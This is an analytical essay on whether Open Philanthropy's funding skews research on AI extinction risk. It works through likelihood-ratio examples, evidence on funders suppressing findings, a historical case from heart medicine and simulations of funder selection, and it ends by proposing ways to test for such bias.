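Wyeth earned more money if doctors believed Effexor worked. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation doesn't sell anything that would fetch a higher price if AI were riskier. A foundation that takes its mission seriously should want to know if the risk is tiny, because its money would then do more good elsewhere. An AI developer paying for research on the safety of its own products would be a closer match to Wyeth.

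That makes deliberate distortion less likely, but people can defend a belief as stubbornly as they would defend a product. Foundation staff have published estimates, built careers on a programme and chosen colleagues who agree that it matters. A sincere funder may also be harder to argue with than a cynical one, because it sees its preference for certain researchers as good judgement.

Some evidence suggests that funders try to suppress findings even when they have no profit at stake. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, asked researchers who had run trials of public health programmes whether their funder had tried to delay, change or bury the findings. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18% reported at least one such attempt. The rate was highest, at 28%, for government agencies whose main business wasn't research. Because these agencies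 had policies to defend rather than products to sell, they are a better comparison for a foundation than a drug company is.

None of the researchers with philanthropic funding reported suppression, but this is only weak evidence in Open Philanthropy's favor. None of those with industry funding reported it either, although the evidence of bias is strongest for industry, and both groups were too small for a zero to mean much. Half the researchers approached never replied, so the true rate of suppression could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, depending on what had happened to them. The sample also came from published trials, so it couldn't include a study that a funder had suppressed completely.

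### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The evidence here is that FRI published the low forecast, won a prize for it and later received more money from Open Philanthropy. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the ones in this example are illustrative.

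Suppose a funder that punishes unwelcome findings would let all three things happen 20% of the time, and a tolerant funder 90% of the time. The evidence is then 4.5 times as likely under the tolerant funder. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a punishing funder from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. A critic who started at 80% would end at 47%, which is a large change for one case to produce.

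Now suppose the biased funder chooses people and questions that lean its way but never punishes anyone. It has little reason to interfere with a finished paper, so it might allow publication, prize and renewal 85% of the time. The ratio is then barely above one, so someone who began at 50% moves to about 49%, and the critic who began at 80% moves to 79%.

| Suspected kind of funder | Chance it allows all three | Chance a tolerant funder does | Belief in the suspicion, from 50% | From 80% |
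|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes unwelcome findings | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% | 47% |
| Only selects people and questions | 0.85 | 0.9 | 49% | 79% |

Different guesses would change the first row a lot but would hardly change the second, unless someone could explain why a selecting funder would object to a paper like this one.

Other cases, such as FRI's eight-week study and the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, add less evidence than they would if they were independent. Three independent cases with ratios of 4.5 would have a combined ratio of about 91, enough to settle the question of punishment for almost anybody. But all three cases concern the same foundation's reaction, FRI published two of them, and some of the same skeptics took part in both of those. Whatever explains one outcome probably explains much of the others, so the real figure is far below 91.

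### How selection can mislead an honest field

An episode in heart medicine shows why a funder that chooses whom to fund can be tolerant. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and wanted to know whether patients lived longer. Others, notably Joel Morganroth, judged the drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

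In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe how the manufacturers then funded the enthusiasts, who published prolifically, wrote the textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When one early enthusiast, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts, but they mostly left the doubters alone and paid for other people's work. Morganroth's views did not change after he took the money. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

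Several researchers with industry funding helped lead that trial. A defender of the manufacturers could have cited it as proof that the researchers they funded were independent. That would have been true of those individuals, but the field had still gone wrong for a decade.

Holman and Bruner also built a simulation to check that this could happen without anyone bending a result, even unconsciously. In it, 20 scientists choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Each scientist's methods make a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company that sells the worse treatment funds anyone whose methods put that treatment's success rate above 48%. The money lets those scientists run more experiments, so colleagues see more of their data and newcomers are more likely to learn their methods. Even modest funding made the community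 noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment.

The effect depends on scientists using different methods, because a company can't pick favourites among scientists who all work the same way. Adding an independent agency that funded the most productive scientists strengthened the effect, since the company's money had made its favourites productive. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, found the same pattern when the company had to learn from experience which scientists suited it. In their model, a second funder that gave out money at random largely reversed the effect.

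The modellers in the simulation know which treatment is better, but nobody knows the true chance of extinction from AI, so a funder that favours worried researchers might be moving the field towards the truth. The simulation can't show that Open Philanthropy has misled anyone, but it does show that honest, well-treated grantees can publish their work and the field can still be badly skewed. That is why 85% was a reasonable guess for the selecting funder.

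### The trouble with picked examples

The worked example assumed that somebody chose the tournament as a test before its results were known, but people usually choose their examples afterwards. Suppose a funder tries to suppress unwelcome studies and each one has only a 20% chance of surviving. If there are 20 such studies, four survive on average, and the chance that the funder's defenders have at least one to cite is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

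The table shows the effect on someone who starts at 50% and learns only that at least one unwelcome study got through. This person compares the funder with a tolerant one that has a 90% chance of letting each study through.

| Unwelcome studies | Chance at least one survives the suppressing funder | Belief that the funder suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 49% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
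| 10 | 89% | 47% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

If a funder has backed 20 studies with unwelcome results, the publication of one is almost no evidence about whether the funder suppresses such results. This calculation assumes that each study is published or suppressed independently, but a funder with a firm policy might suppress all 20 or none. Either way, we need to count how many such studies were done and how many were published, because 4 out of 20 would suggest far more suppression than 18 out of 20.

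The tournament belongs above the bottom row. The organisers advertised publicly for participants, so anyone could have named it as a test in the spring of 2022, and there were not 20 similar tournaments to choose from. But people cite it in this argument because it ended well for the funder's reputation, and nobody has a list of smaller projects that might have ended badly. It therefore seems to be stronger evidence than an anecdote but weaker than a random draw.

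Critics also choose which examples to cite. If one in five surveys has a leading question through ordinary carelessness, a critic who looks at 20 surveys by Open Philanthropy's grantees will almost certainly find one. The AI Impacts survey would be evidence of funder bias only if leading questions were less common in surveys with other funding.

### The four claims, given who paid

A likelihood ratio also depends on what the funder wanted and what it could do about it, so the tournament's tangled finances matter here.

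The first form of funder bias to consider is suppression. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but it was funding FRI's research during the write-up and very probably knew the result some months before publication. It had the means and arguably a motive to suppress the result, so its restraint counts as evidence against funder bias. The LTFF also had a motive of sorts, because it had hoped for forecasts that outsiders would believe. Publication doesn't show, however, that the unnamed donor who gave the largest share was tolerant of unwelcome results, because that donor may have hoped for a low number.

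Much the same reasoning applies to claims of altered results, though critics have rarely accused anyone of changing a median. FRI's drafts would be better evidence than the published paper about whether wording was softened.

Open Philanthropy's record helps it most on the question of whether it punishes unwelcome findings, because there it doesn't matter who paid for the original work. The foundation could have cut FRI's funding after the paper appeared, but increased it instead. However, it also valued FRI's forecasting methods, so even a resentful funder might have renewed. If that raises the chance of a punishing funder renewing from 20% to 40%, someone who began with a 50% belief that Open Philanthropy punishes unwelcome findings would end at about 31%.

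The tournament is almost no evidence against selection, because Open Philanthropy didn't pay for it. Suppose a selecting funder would commission an open test of its central belief 30% of the time, and an unbiased funder 60%. A starting belief of 50% in selection would then have fallen to about 32% if Open Philanthropy had paid, but falls only to 49% because it didn't. The foundation did fund the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report and the eight-week study, so those are a better starting point for defending it against the charge of selection.

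### People who hold back

Grantees can fear a funder even if it is entirely tolerant. The best-known account of such fear comes from two researchers, one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the other at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, argues that the study of human extinction is ambitious and influential enough to need higher standards. When they released it, they reported that some people in the field had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending major funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The two researchers said they didn't know whether the fear was justified.

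One reply came from someone who disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. They noted that the Future of Humanity Institute had regularly received grants from the foundation and found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. The Cambridge centre didn't appear in the foundation's grants database, so it had no grants to lose. The commenter had spent years around the movement's leaders and had looked for a documented case of retaliation without ever finding one.

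One of the paper's two writers largely agreed. This writer's dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would take criticism well, and the frightened scholars had offered no convincing reason for their fear. The writer worried instead about people between the foundation and junior researchers, who influenced the researchers' funding and jobs and acted as though the foundation would retaliate. A funder can't fix that just by behaving well, because those people stop the criticism before it reaches the funder.

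Critics of the movement later argued that there are few examples of silenced work because the silencing succeeds. They may be right, but there would also be few examples if nobody were silenced, so the shortage can't support either side. There is better evidence for the fear itself. The researchers' account is second-hand and doesn't name the scholars, but EA Funds said publicly that it hoped people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and Sempere spoke more freely once his grant was ending.

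A member of the foundation's AI governance team wrote in its defence in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. This is relevant and covers more than one example, but it has the same weakness as the surviving studies. Hundreds could be most of the foundation's grantees or a small minority, and the claim doesn't separate people who doubt the danger from people who disagree about something else. The same person warned that outsiders' guesses about why the foundation had rejected a proposal were usually wrong. If so, rejected applicants will often suspect a political reason where there was none, and their friends will conclude that disagreeing with the foundation puts funding at risk.

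The tournament has little bearing on funder bias. Tetlock had a reputation and other sources of support long before Open Philanthropy funded him, so a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year grant can't infer much from how the foundation treated Tetlock.

### Two good objections

Tetlock's standing also makes the tournament's publication weaker evidence against suppression. Burying the tournament would have meant silencing a scholar known for publishing results that embarrass experts, and 169 participants would have wondered what had happened to their forecasts. A funder willing to bury an obscure paper might have let this one through. If that raises the chance of the whole outcome under a funder that punishes unwelcome results to 60%, a 50% starting belief that the funder does so falls only to 40%.

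This argument is persuasive about publication but much less so about funding. Blocking the paper would have caused a scandal, but hardly anyone would have noticed if the February 2025 general support had been half as large or had never arrived. Open Philanthropy could have punished FRI this way with almost no risk of scandal, and it didn't. A figure closer to 30% than 40% seems fair.

Defenders can reasonably object that Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views and paid prizes for them, which a foundation that wanted only alarm had no need to do. Critics can say that the prizes were an inexpensive way to gain a reputation for openness, but if tolerating criticism and not tolerating it both count as signs of bias, no behaviour could clear a funder. What happened does seem different from what Sacks's talk of propaganda money would lead us to expect.

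The objection works less well against people who complain about the balance of the field, since they never predicted that the foundation would retaliate.

### What a proper test would need

Oostrom's study is a good model for testing funder bias in AI risk research. Researchers could find pairs of studies that ask the same question about AI risk but have different funders, then have people who don't know the funders rate how alarming each study is. They could compare Open Philanthropy's grantees with those of government agencies, universities and AI companies, whose interests are often the opposite. This doesn't require knowing the true risk, because the comparison is between funders.

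Detecting funder bias can take many studies. Suppose half of independent studies reached an alarming conclusion and Open Philanthropy's were 1.27 times as likely to do so, a bias of ordinary size in pharmaceutical research. Researchers would need roughly 200 studies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a bias as large as the one in the Effexor trials, they would need about ten in each group. A modest number of comparisons could therefore rule out gross distortion, but a bias of the ordinary pharmaceutical size might go unnoticed for years.

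The count would have to include unpublished work. McCrabb and colleagues recommend a public registry of government-funded studies that records the terms of the funding, and they recommend that journals require authors to disclose those terms. A similar registry for AI risk would list each project before its results were known, along with any right the funder had to review drafts. FRI could already publish its grant agreements if its funders agreed.

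Testing whether the foundation punishes researchers for reporting low risks requires following researchers over time, to see whether those who reported low risks won fewer later grants than equally productive colleagues who reported high ones. The records would have to include rejected applications, which only the foundation holds, as well as grants. An anonymous survey could ask about self-censorship, provided it reached rejected applicants and people who had left the field as well as current grantees. It should ask about particular drafts that people dropped or softened, since answers to general questions about fear are mostly rumours.

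Selection is the hardest kind of funder bias to test for, because choosing people is a funder's job. Coefficient Giving could compare the views on AI that all applicants held before applying with those of the successful ones. It could also draw lots among proposals that its staff rate about equally good, an approach that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's results would support. Winners and losers of the lottery should hold the same views on average at the start, so any later difference in what they publish would come from the grant. A cheaper experiment would send forecasters identical questions about extinction and randomly vary which funder the invitation names. If people gave higher estimates when they thought Open Philanthropy was paying, that would be direct evidence of funder influence, which arguments about the tournament cannot provide.
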